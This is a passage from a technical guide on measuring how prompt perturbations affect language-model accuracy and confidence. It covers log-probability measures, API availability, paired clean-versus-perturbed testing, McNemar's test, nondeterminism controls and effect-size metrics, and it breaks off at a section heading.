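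Averaging over tokens can make a fluent answer look more certain than it is. Suppose the model answers with a full sentence, "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", in seven tokens. "Black" still has a probability of 0.30 and the other six have 0.98 each. The geometric mean is now 0.83 instead of 0.64, yet the model is no surer which sea it is. The summed log-probability barely changes, because the extra words are nearly certain. In other answers it can change a lot, because even twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a total probability of only 0.36. A perturbation can therefore change either measure just by making the model's answers longer or shorter, so the number of tokens should be recorded too. The cleanest solution is to score only the tokens that state the answer.

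*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) raises both concerns about the geometric mean and reports a case where it was useless. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model compressed to 4-bit precision, answered 2,000 questions about ordinary, unblurred photographs. Its confidence averaged 0.999 and was at least 0.9 for every answer, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. A threshold below 0.999 would have let through all the errors. SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, was right less often (47.8%), but its confidence varied from answer to answer.

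Erol suggests that instruction tuning and short answers may push the top token's probability close to 1. That could explain the high confidence on the questions, but all 2,000 of the model's image captions also fell in the top confidence band. A caption has many reasonable wordings, so near-certainty about every one is suspicious. Recording the probabilities after applying a temperature close to zero would produce the same pattern, so it is worth checking whether this happened.

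The captions are also a real example of the effect Xia and colleagues simulated, in which a constant confidence score looks well calibrated. Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word with the reference, which made 91% of them correct. Because confidence stayed near 0.999 on both tasks, this high accuracy lowered the calibration error from 0.443 on the questions to 0.087 on the captions.

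A confidence score that never varies on clean inputs can't reveal much about perturbed ones. This lack of variation can occur when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, for example. A histogram of confidence on clean inputs takes a minute to draw and shows the problem before the tester runs the perturbed inputs.

### When the measures disagree

Entropy and the perplexity of an answer can move in opposite directions, even though both are computed from the same probabilities. Suppose a model gives Yes and No a probability of 0.50 each. The entropy is 0.69, and the perplexity of the answer Yes is 2. After a perturbation, Yes has a probability of 0.55 and three other tokens have 0.15 each. The rise in entropy to 1.18 suggests that the model has become less confident, although the perplexity of Yes has fallen to 1.82, which suggests more confidence.

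Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (*Prompt PerturbAItions*, 2026) found a mild version of this. They took 900 open-ended questions with short answers, 300 each from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Easy (elementary science), and added one word to the end of each. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or an insult at one of three toxicity levels, based on Google's automatic toxicity scores. Seven models answered each question with a single token, using greedy decoding.

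A regression for the five open models then related the toxicity score to each measure, allowing for differences between models and questions. The entropy coefficients were positive on all three benchmarks (0.071 on ARC-Easy, 0.059 on MMLU and 0.013 on GSM8K). The perplexity coefficients were slightly negative (−0.020, −0.002 and −0.001), and the MMLU one was not significant. Shimgekar and colleagues describe perplexity as the confidence of the generated response, so for a one-token answer it should equal 1 divided by the token's probability. If so, toxic words spread out the rest of the distribution but leave the top token about as likely as before. A tester who recorded only entropy would therefore report that toxic wording makes models less certain, while one who recorded only perplexity would report no change or a tiny one in the other direction.

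The accuracy results depend heavily on the one-token limit. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points, first for one-token answers and then for free-form answers.

| Model | One token: clean | Random word | Highly toxic word | Free-form: clean | Random word | Highly toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | −4.4 | −2.7 | 76.2 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
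| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | −13.2 | −12.1 | 79.4 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | −8.7 | −8.8 | 13.3 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | −6.5 | −3.9 | 30.8 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | −3.4 | −3.1 | 38.2 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 | 18.0 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | −3.6 | −2.6 | 39.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The drop was statistically significant in 24 of the 35 combinations of model and word type with one-token answers, but in only 4 with free-form answers. Toxicity also mattered less than the headline result suggests, since a random word caused a larger drop than a mild insult in six of the seven models.

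Gemini's large losses came mostly from GSM8K, where a random word cut its one-token accuracy from 82% to 53%. Over all three benchmarks, Gemini lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the strongest insults came at the end of the question, but less than 2% when they came in the middle. A plausible explanation is that a stray word just before the answer led the model to begin its reply with something other than the answer, and so be marked wrong under the one-token limit. If so, the free-form results better measure how much ability the models lost. The entropy and perplexity figures come from the one-token runs, so they may partly reflect this effect too.

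Measures can also give different results when one of them is based on the text a model writes. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and had six small models continue them. They measured output change as the edit distance between the clean and perturbed continuations, scaled from 0 to 1. They also computed the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is higher for less probable text. The results below are for GPT-2, which had a negative log-likelihood of 3.92 on the clean passages.

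| Perturbation | Output change | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| 30% of words replaced at random | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| 30% of characters replaced | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| 50% of characters replaced | 0.93 | 6.73 |

Replacing tokens and replacing words changed the output equally but produced very different likelihoods. Replacing 50% of characters instead of 30% changed the output more, yet improved the likelihood. Tokenization probably explains this. Heavily corrupted text breaks up into single characters, and guessing one of a few dozen characters is easier than guessing one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. The study used small, mostly old models and continuations with no right answer, so it offers no evidence about which measure tracks correctness. It does show that negative log-likelihood can fall even when the model isn't handling corrupted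 text better.

Per-token figures are also hard to compare between models with different vocabularies. Suppose two models each give "Black Sea" a total probability of 0.25, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four. The geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.50 and 0.71, even though the phrase is equally probable under both.

Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2 models with Qwen2.5 models. With 5% of tokens replaced, the GPT-2 models' negative log-likelihood was higher by 0.438. It had already been 0.592 higher on clean text, so it rose less than the Qwen2.5 models' did. Subtracting the clean-text values therefore reversed the ranking, but Chan and colleagues warn that even the corrected figures are not comparable across tokenizers. Dividing the summed log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens helps, because every model then has the same divisor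 for the same text.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

A tester who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Commercial interfaces provide far fewer of these probabilities, and often none for the newest models. The table shows what is available as of December 2026.

| Interface | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
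| Anthropic: Claude through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | No |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user |

The OpenAI entries are based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which instructs developers to remove log-probability requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. On the other three models, the tester measures a mode without reasoning, and the results may not carry over to the mode most people use.

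Where the feature works, the API returns each output token, its log-probability and the most likely alternatives, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. A post in the forum thread *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* gives the maximum as 20 alternatives. If the right answer isn't among them, the tester knows only that its probability was no higher than that of the last one listed. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that the log-probabilities were empty whenever a request enforced a JSON format.

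Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface does not return log-probabilities, which is easy to miss because requesting them causes no error. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores the setting and always leaves the log-probability field empty. The page refers developers to Anthropic's own interface for several other missing features, but not for this one.

The evidence on Google is less formal. Google introduced log-probabilities on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that used to work had started to fail. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing support was a bug, and a reply on Google's developer forum described it as intended for the 3.x models. J_Kvt still got log-probabilities from Gemini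 2.5 Flash.

When log-probabilities are unavailable, the best substitute is to sample the model's answer to the same question many times and count the answers. The share of runs giving the most common answer estimates confidence, and the share giving the right answer estimates correct-answer probability. This method also works for reasoning models, and it handles alternative spellings if the scoring accepts them.

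Confidence estimated from repeated runs is noisy. If 16 of 20 runs agree, the estimate is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.09, so 20 runs can't reliably detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 on a single question. Averaging over several hundred questions reduces the error. Twenty runs also can't reliably establish very high confidence, because a model that gives an answer with probability 0.90 will give it in all 20 runs about one time in eight. Repeated runs can also get expensive, because some interfaces, such as Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible one, return only one answer per request.

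Asking the model to state its confidence takes fewer resources, but stated confidence is a different measurement from token probability. A tester who uses it should do so for both the clean and perturbed versions of the input, and shouldn't compare it with another model's log-probabilities.

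## Running the clean and perturbed tests as pairs

Pairing the clean and perturbed results requires no extra testing, because a robustness test runs both versions of each item anyway. The paired records show which answers changed, whereas two accuracy figures show only the net change.

### Setting up the pairs

Both runs should use the same items, instructions, answer options, decoding settings, length limit and scoring rule, except for the part of the input chosen for perturbation. If the tester is adding typos to the questions, for example, the instructions and options stay clean. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, which tested how well three models call software tools. They changed the layout of the user's message or added a neutral instruction, but left the tool descriptions and the answer key unchanged. They also fixed the list of 150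 items before the first run, and their program stopped if the provider began serving a different model.

Each item needs several perturbed versions, because the effect of a single random typo depends on which word it hits. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, made ten perturbed versions of each question. They sampled two answers to each version and 20 to the clean question, so the clean and perturbed conditions each had 20 trials.

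The right answers should vary too. Suppose typos make a model more likely to answer No. If No is the right answer to every question, accuracy will rise and the model will look robust. With equal numbers of Yes and No questions, the same tendency produces harmful flips on the Yes questions and corrections on the No questions, so the tester can see it. In a multiple-choice test, the right option should appear about equally often in each position.

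Invalid answers and refusals count as wrong, but they need their own label. A model that starts producing unreadable replies has a different fault from one that picks the wrong answer, and an unreadable reply has no answer confidence to compare. In the test by Chen and colleagues, malformed output made up 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures, 7% of Llama 3.3 70B's and under 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. If a connection is lost and the tester can't recover the result, the tester should remove the item from every run rather than count it as wrong, so that the remaining pairs are complete.

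### The five outcomes of a pair

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort pairs into five outcomes in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, a study of image classifiers. The table applies these outcomes to an invented test of 100 multiple-choice questions.

| Outcome | Clean answer | Perturbed answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong | 10 |
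| Correction | Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Same error | Wrong | The same wrong answer | 15 |
| Different error | Wrong | Another wrong answer | 7 |

The model gets 70 questions right when they are clean (60 + 10) and 68 when they are perturbed (60 + 8). Accuracy drops by only 2 points, which is the 10 harmful flips minus the 8 corrections. But 18 answers changed correctness, and 25 changed in total, including those that went from one wrong answer to another. Yes/No questions have only four outcomes, because each has only one wrong answer.

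A two-point drop could also come from two harmful flips and no corrections, which would be a much milder result for someone relying on the model. In the table, though, one in seven of the answers that were right on the clean test became wrong under perturbation.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Zhang and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in recent models. They placed about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before each question and measured how often the models answered correctly with and without them. The table gives their results for five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

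| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Average change per question, either direction | Average drop on the worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but the model lost about 20 points on the questions where its performance fell most. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed within 0.9 points of its clean value and GPT-5.4's within 2.1. The largest average change per question was 13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the science benchmark GPQA. In that case the change also showed up in accuracy, which rose by 8.5 points.

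Sampling noise inflates the last two columns, because an average of absolute changes is above zero even when the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both sides of the comparison from the clean answers, then subtracted it. For GPT-4.1, it accounted for 2.2 of the original 6.5 points per question. They also split each model's trials in half at random and found that the changes in the two halves were correlated (0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro), which noise alone would not produce.

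Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00. A list of questions that one model finds fragile is therefore little help in testing another.

These models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A low level of reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, and asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its average change per question from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Models that reason at length are probably more stable, although some questions were still badly affected even at high reasoning effort.

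### Keeping the records linked

A tester who saves only the five totals can still lose important information. Wei and colleagues show this with two images of the same class and a system that accepts any prediction with a confidence of at least 0.8. On the clean images, the classifier is right both times, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. On the perturbed images, it is right once at 0.6 and wrong once at 0.8. Without a record of which perturbed image came from which clean one, the wrong prediction could belong to either image.

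| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| One possibility | Right at 0.9, then right at 0.6 | Right at 0.6, then wrong at 0.8 |
| The other | Right at 0.9, then wrong at 0.8 | Right at 0.6, then right at 0.6 |

Both histories contain one image that stayed right and one harmful flip, so the totals are identical. In the first, the system stops accepting a prediction that is still right, which leads to an unnecessary check. In the second, an answer changes from right to wrong, and the system accepts it both before and after the change. The average fall in correct-answer probability on the image that stayed right is 0.3 in the first history and zero in the second.

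Extra totals help only partly. Using results from 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues calculated the range of possible values for the share of images that were classified correctly in both tests but accepted only in the clean one. Knowing how many images of each class were right both times narrowed that range by only 14% to 31% on average. The same arithmetic applies to text. Saving an item number with every answer and its probabilities lets evaluators match the two tests and calculate the share exactly.

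### The unchanged-input control

A model may change some answers even when the input stays the same. To measure this, the tester runs the clean inputs twice and counts the answers that change. If a perturbation changes 18 answers in 100 and an unchanged rerun changes 2, the perturbation is probably responsible for most of the 18. If the rerun changes 15, most of the 18 could be ordinary variation between runs.

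Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee zero flips. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then changes the logits slightly. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated this effect in a model with half a billion parameters. Running the same text alone twice gave no flips. Running it alone and then in a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Even a small rate adds up over a long answer. When a fine-tuned version of the model solved GSM8K problems at both batch sizes, 53.8% of its solutions differed somewhere in the text.

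Many of those differences don't affect the final answer, so flips in correctness are a more useful measure. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared runs with the same instruction and items but different batching and server load. At most 1.5% of items flipped on short classification tasks, while 9.3% to 9.8% flipped on GSM8K, where the answers are long.

The number format can also change a model's answers. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in BF16 and FP16, two common ways of storing a number in 16 bits. Between 49% and 100% of outputs differed, depending on the model and task. On 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 9 were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. So 19 answers flipped without any perturbation, while accuracy changed by only one point. Llama 3.2 3B, which used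 its normal chat format and scored 66%, had a flip rate of only 2%. Qwen had a bare prompt, so its 19% flip rate is probably high for a properly configured test.

An unchanged-input control can also miss noise. Du and colleagues got identical outputs from repeated runs in the same format. So if a tester sent the clean questions to a BF16 server and the perturbed ones to an FP16 server, two clean runs on the BF16 server would match, and the tester would blame the perturbation for every flip the format caused. Batch size and text length can hide noise in a similar way. In one model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, batching had no effect on 512-token sequences, but some batch sizes disturbed about half the positions in 384-token sequences.

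It is safest to mix the clean, repeated and perturbed inputs in random order and send them all to the same system under the same load. A tester who controls the hardware can also run the model with 32-bit numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that this made greedy decoding much more reproducible across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

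For commercial models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.7% to 2.7% of items changed at least once in ten reruns at temperature 0. They report that the spread was 11 to 58 times larger under harmless prompt changes than across reruns, but this ratio compares the spread of individual results under prompt changes with the spread of the overall score across reruns. Counts give a fairer comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, one item in 150 changed at least once across the reruns, while pairs of prompt versions disagreed on 0.9% to 3.5% of 750 matched trials. The prompt changes still had the larger effect, and overall accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% throughout.

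If the model samples its answers at a higher temperature, one clean and one perturbed answer are not enough. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, draw several answers from each prompt and measure how similar the answers are within and between the clean and perturbed groups. They then shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. The method works with any model, but in their tests it detected only 2% to 23% of real changes, depending on the model, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

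### A second control for specific claims

Comparing an edited question with an unchanged rerun can show that the edit had an effect, but not that the effect came from the feature the tester meant to change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

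They recommend comparing the edit with a harmless paraphrase that alters about the same share of tokens, because paraphrases that alter more tokens cause more flips. On one medical question type, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

In another test with two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the models' sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the paraphrases. Testers therefore need the paraphrase control to claim that typos are especially harmful, though the unchanged rerun is enough to claim that typos change answers.

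### Testing the change in accuracy

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results. It uses only the items whose correctness changed, because the others don't show which condition is better. It compares the number of items that went from right to wrong (*b*) with the number that went from wrong to right (*c*). *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual version, which includes a small continuity correction because the counts are whole numbers.

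$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|10-8|-1)^2}{18} = 0.06$$

The p-value is 0.81, meaning that if harmful flips and corrections were equally likely, 18 changes would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 8 about 81% of the time. The two-point drop is therefore no evidence that the perturbation lowers accuracy.

With so few changed items, it is better to calculate the p-value exactly, treating the changes as 18 tosses of a fair coin. Here the exact p-value is also 0.81. A lopsided split can be convincing with even fewer changes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes 8 of 20 items and breaks 1, giving an exact p-value of 0.04.

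A perturbation can change many answers and still give a high p-value, because McNemar's test only measures whether the changes favour one direction. For example, 50 harmful flips and 50 corrections would give no sign of a problem. The total number of changes needs a separate comparison with the unchanged-input control.

An interval is more informative than a p-value alone. Each item gets a score of −1 for a harmful flip, +1 for a correction and 0 otherwise. In the example, these scores have a mean of −0.02 and a standard error of 0.042, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Treating the two runs as unrelated groups ignores that they used the same questions, and would give an unnecessarily large standard error of 0.065.

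*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for calculating, from the same scores, how many items a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% significance level.

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.18}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}500$$

Here δ is the drop and σ²_D is the variance of the item scores, which for a small drop is close to the share of items that changed correctness. A test of 100 questions is therefore far too small to detect a two-point drop when 18% of answers change. An unpaired test would need about 8,400 questions per condition. Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard.

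Several standard sample-size calculators give a figure for unrelated groups, and users may try to adjust it for paired tests by multiplying by one minus the correlation between the paired results. Kotawala shows that this gives about half the required number of items when the difference in accuracy is small. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 515 items instead of 1,028.

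### Testing the change in log-probability

For each item, the tester subtracts the clean log-probability of the correct answer from the perturbed one, then averages the differences.

$$d_i = \log P(\text{correct} \mid \text{perturbed}_i) - \log P(\text{correct} \mid \text{clean}_i) \qquad \bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the mean difference over the 100 questions is −0.12, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.50. The 95% interval is −0.22 to −0.02, so the correct answers have become less probable, by about 11% on a geometric average. The accuracy test on the same questions showed no clear change.

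Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of thousands of short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the wording from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because most of the model's preferences were far too strong for a shift that small to reverse.

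A few extreme items can dominate the mean. If one correct answer falls from a probability of 0.5 to one in a million, its log-probability drops by about 13, which moves the mean of 100 items by 0.13, more than the whole effect in the example above. The tester should also look at the median and check the largest changes by hand.

When the differences are very uneven, a bootstrap interval is safer than the formula. The tester draws 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean difference. After the tester repeats this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. Each item's clean and perturbed results must be drawn together to preserve the pairing. The same method works for confidence, but when the model's answer has flipped, the change in confidence compares two different answers.

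### Several versions of the same item

A test with 100 questions and five perturbed versions of each has 500 pairs, but they are not independent. If one perturbation changes the model's result on a question, the others often do too, and all five pairs share the same clean result. If the five versions always behaved identically, the test would have only 100 independent observations, and treating them as 500 would make the standard error too small by a factor of 2.2.

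*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Another option is to average the five differences for each question and analyze the 100 averages. The basic form of McNemar's test needs one pair per question, so it suits a single version or a majority result across versions.

The correction can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the method for language models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, cites Miller for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated samples of the same item. Questions that share a passage or subject can also be related. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject, the benchmark was too small to separate six of nine neighbouring leaderboard positions,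 up from four without the grouping.

Extra versions and repeated runs reduce noise within each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 problems. A model with 50% accuracy on it has an unpaired standard error of 4 points. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers reduced the error of a comparison to between 1 and 2 points. But once each question's average is stable, only more questions will narrow the confidence interval.

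### Absolute drop, relative drop and Cohen's h

Studies report the drop in accuracy in three ways. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy. The relative drop is that difference divided by clean accuracy. Cohen's *h*, which *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* proposes as a robustness measure, is the difference between the two accuracies after both are transformed.

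$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{perturbed}}} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{clean}}}$$

It ranges from −π to π, and a negative value means accuracy fell. Some studies divide it by π to get a range from −1 to 1.

| Accuracy, clean to perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 68% | 2 points | 2.9% | −0.04 |
| 98% to 96% | 2 points | 2.0% | −0.12 |
| 10% to 8% | 2 points | 20% | −0.07 |
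| 80% to 10% | 70 points | 87.5% | −1.57 |
| 10% to 80% | −70 points | −700% | 1.57 |
| 0% to 50% | −50 points | Undefined | 1.57 |

The relative drop is the hardest to use. It makes a weak model's small loss look large, and it treats gains and losses of the same size very differently. It is also undefined when the clean score is zero, which is common when a study calculates the drop for each item, because a single clean answer scores either 0 or 1. Studies then leave out every item that the model answered wrong in the clean version and right in some perturbed version, so the average omits these corrections.

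Cohen's *h* treats gains and losses alike and gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of errors, which is arguably worse than a fall from 70% to 68%. The usual threshold for a small effect is 0.2, so all three two-point drops in the table count as negligible. But *h* is harder to explain than a drop in points, and when computed from two overall accuracies, it can't distinguish 10 harmful flips and 8 corrections from 2 harmful flips and no corrections.

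Taking the absolute value of *h* for each item before averaging stops changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 37% to 33% across many rewordings. The average of *h* divided by π was −0.04, but the average of its absolute value was 0.15, so answers were changing in both directions. Like the absolute changes that Zhang and colleagues measured, this average includes noise and needs an unchanged-input control. For most reports, the absolute drop in accuracy with its interval, next to the numbers of harmful flips and corrections, is clearer than either alternative.

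### Why clean-correct items exaggerate the damage

Some testers keep only the items that the model answered correctly in the clean test, reasoning that it can't lose an ability it never had. This sets clean accuracy to 100%, so perturbed accuracy can only stay the same or fall. In the 100-question example, the tester would keep 70 items, and accuracy on them would fall from 100% to 86% because the model still answered 60 correctly after perturbation. This 14-point drop is seven times the drop on the full set, because the selection removed all 8 corrections and kept all 10 harmful flips.

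Noise alone can produce a drop like this. In Du and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 problems in BF16 but got 9 of them wrong in FP16. A tester who kept only those 27 would report a fall from 100% to 67%, although the questions were identical and accuracy on the full set rose by a point. Keeping only the 28 problems solved in FP16 would make BF16 look harmful instead.

A tester can avoid this by selecting items with one clean run and measuring clean accuracy with another. The second run loses some of the lucky answers from the first, so it gives a fair baseline for the perturbed run, but only if it is exposed to the same noise as the perturbed run. Zhang and colleagues checked their figures for the worst-hit questions in the same way, choosing the questions with half of the trials and measuring them with the other half. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's average drop on the worst-hit tenth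 was 36.8 points when they used the same trials for both steps and 29.0 points when they used separate trials.

The items answered correctly in the clean test are still the right ones for measuring how often a perturbation makes a correct answer wrong. In the example, that rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%. It is best reported with the rate at which the perturbation corrects answers that were wrong in the clean test, which is 8 out of 30, or 27%.

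## Why confidence and accuracy move apart

In the worked example of a paired test, accuracy showed no clear change, but the correct answers became about 11% less probable. Some differences like this follow from arithmetic, because correctness and confidence depend on different features of the same score. Larger differences usually need a further explanation, such as a bias towards one answer or reasoning that makes the final token almost certain.

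### The arithmetic of a two-option answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one probability *p*. The log-odds of the right answer are *L* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which equals the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's.

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}} \qquad \text{confidence} = \max(p,\,1-p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|L|}}$$

With greedy decoding, the model answers correctly whenever *L* is above zero. Correctness therefore depends only on the sign of *L*, and confidence depends only on its size. The table shows one question as the perturbation gets heavier.

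| Log-odds of the right answer | Correct-answer probability | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | Right | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.73 | Right | 0.73 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | Wrong | 0.62 |
| −4 | 0.02 | Wrong | 0.98 |

Between the first two rows, confidence falls by 25 points but the answer stays right. Across 100 questions like this one, a tester would see confidence drop sharply with no change in accuracy. Between the last two rows, confidence rises from 0.62 to 0.98 because the model assigns more probability to the wrong answer. If a perturbation moved all 100 questions straight from 4 to −4, accuracy would fall from 100% to zero, but average confidence would be 0.98 before and after.

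Average confidence can stay the same even when confidence changes on every question and accuracy falls. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions, and the log-odds of the correct answer fall from 4 to 1 on half of them and from 1 to −4 on the other half. Average confidence is 0.86 before and after, because the two halves have swapped confidence values, but accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The average probability of the correct answer reveals the change, falling from 0.86 to 0.37.

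The gap between those two averages equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by their average lead over the right answer. In this example, it grows from zero to 0.48. The formula works for any number of options.

When a question has more than two options, a model can answer correctly while giving the right option a probability of only 0.30. Correctness depends only on whether the right option is more probable than the strongest wrong one, while confidence also depends on how the model spreads probability over the other options.

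Temperature scaling, a common way to correct calibration, changes a model's confidence but not its answers. Yu and colleagues fitted a temperature of 2.38 for Gemma-3-27B on clean French questions, then applied it to heavily altered versions of other questions. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, fell from 16.63 points to 3.10, while accuracy stayed at 78.04%.

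### Small edits mostly flip close calls

The French questions show this arithmetic on real, fairly mild perturbations. Yu and colleagues dropped apostrophes, removed accents or added typos from neighbouring keys on a French keyboard. The heavier versions changed about 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and typos. The models chose among two to five options without writing any reasoning.

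The table compares the heavier versions with the clean questions. Flips and corrections are percentages of all 3,360 questions, and the next three columns are changes in percentage points. The last column gives the share of harmful flips that came from the quarter of answers that were initially right and had the smallest probability gap between the top two options.

| Model | Harmful flips | Corrections | Accuracy | Confidence | Correct-answer probability | Flips from narrowest quarter |
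|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.42 | 1.64 | −1.79 | −1.03 | −1.61 | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.68 | 1.37 | −1.31 | −1.46 | −1.42 | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.35 | 1.67 | −0.68 | −1.41 | −1.53 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.30 | 3.96 | −1.34 | −1.10 | −1.40 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.45 | 2.29 | −1.16 | −0.81 | −1.29 | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.68 | 2.05 | −0.63 | −0.49 | −0.84 | 87% |

Qwen3-32B lost about twice as much confidence as accuracy, while Qwen3-8B lost more accuracy than confidence. The differences are small, but they go in both directions, so neither measure would have predicted the other.

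The last column shows that most flips occurred in answers that started with narrow margins. For Qwen3-32B, the counts imply that about 11% of the answers in the narrowest quarter became wrong, compared with about 0.2% of the rest. For Gemma-3-4B, the rates were about 22% and 4%. A small shift in log-odds can reverse an answer that starts at 0.3, but only slightly reduces confidence in one that starts at 4. Acceptance thresholds can use this pattern, as the next section explains.

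The edits also added few confident errors. In five models, the share of all answers that were wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8 changed by less than half a percentage point. In Gemma-3-4B, it fell from 24.55% to 23.33%. These are net figures, so some new confident errors may have replaced old ones.

For light edits like these, the arithmetic explains most of the disagreement between the two measures. It doesn't explain why a perturbation would cause large shifts in many answers at once, or why confidence would stay near 1 while accuracy falls.

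### A push towards one answer

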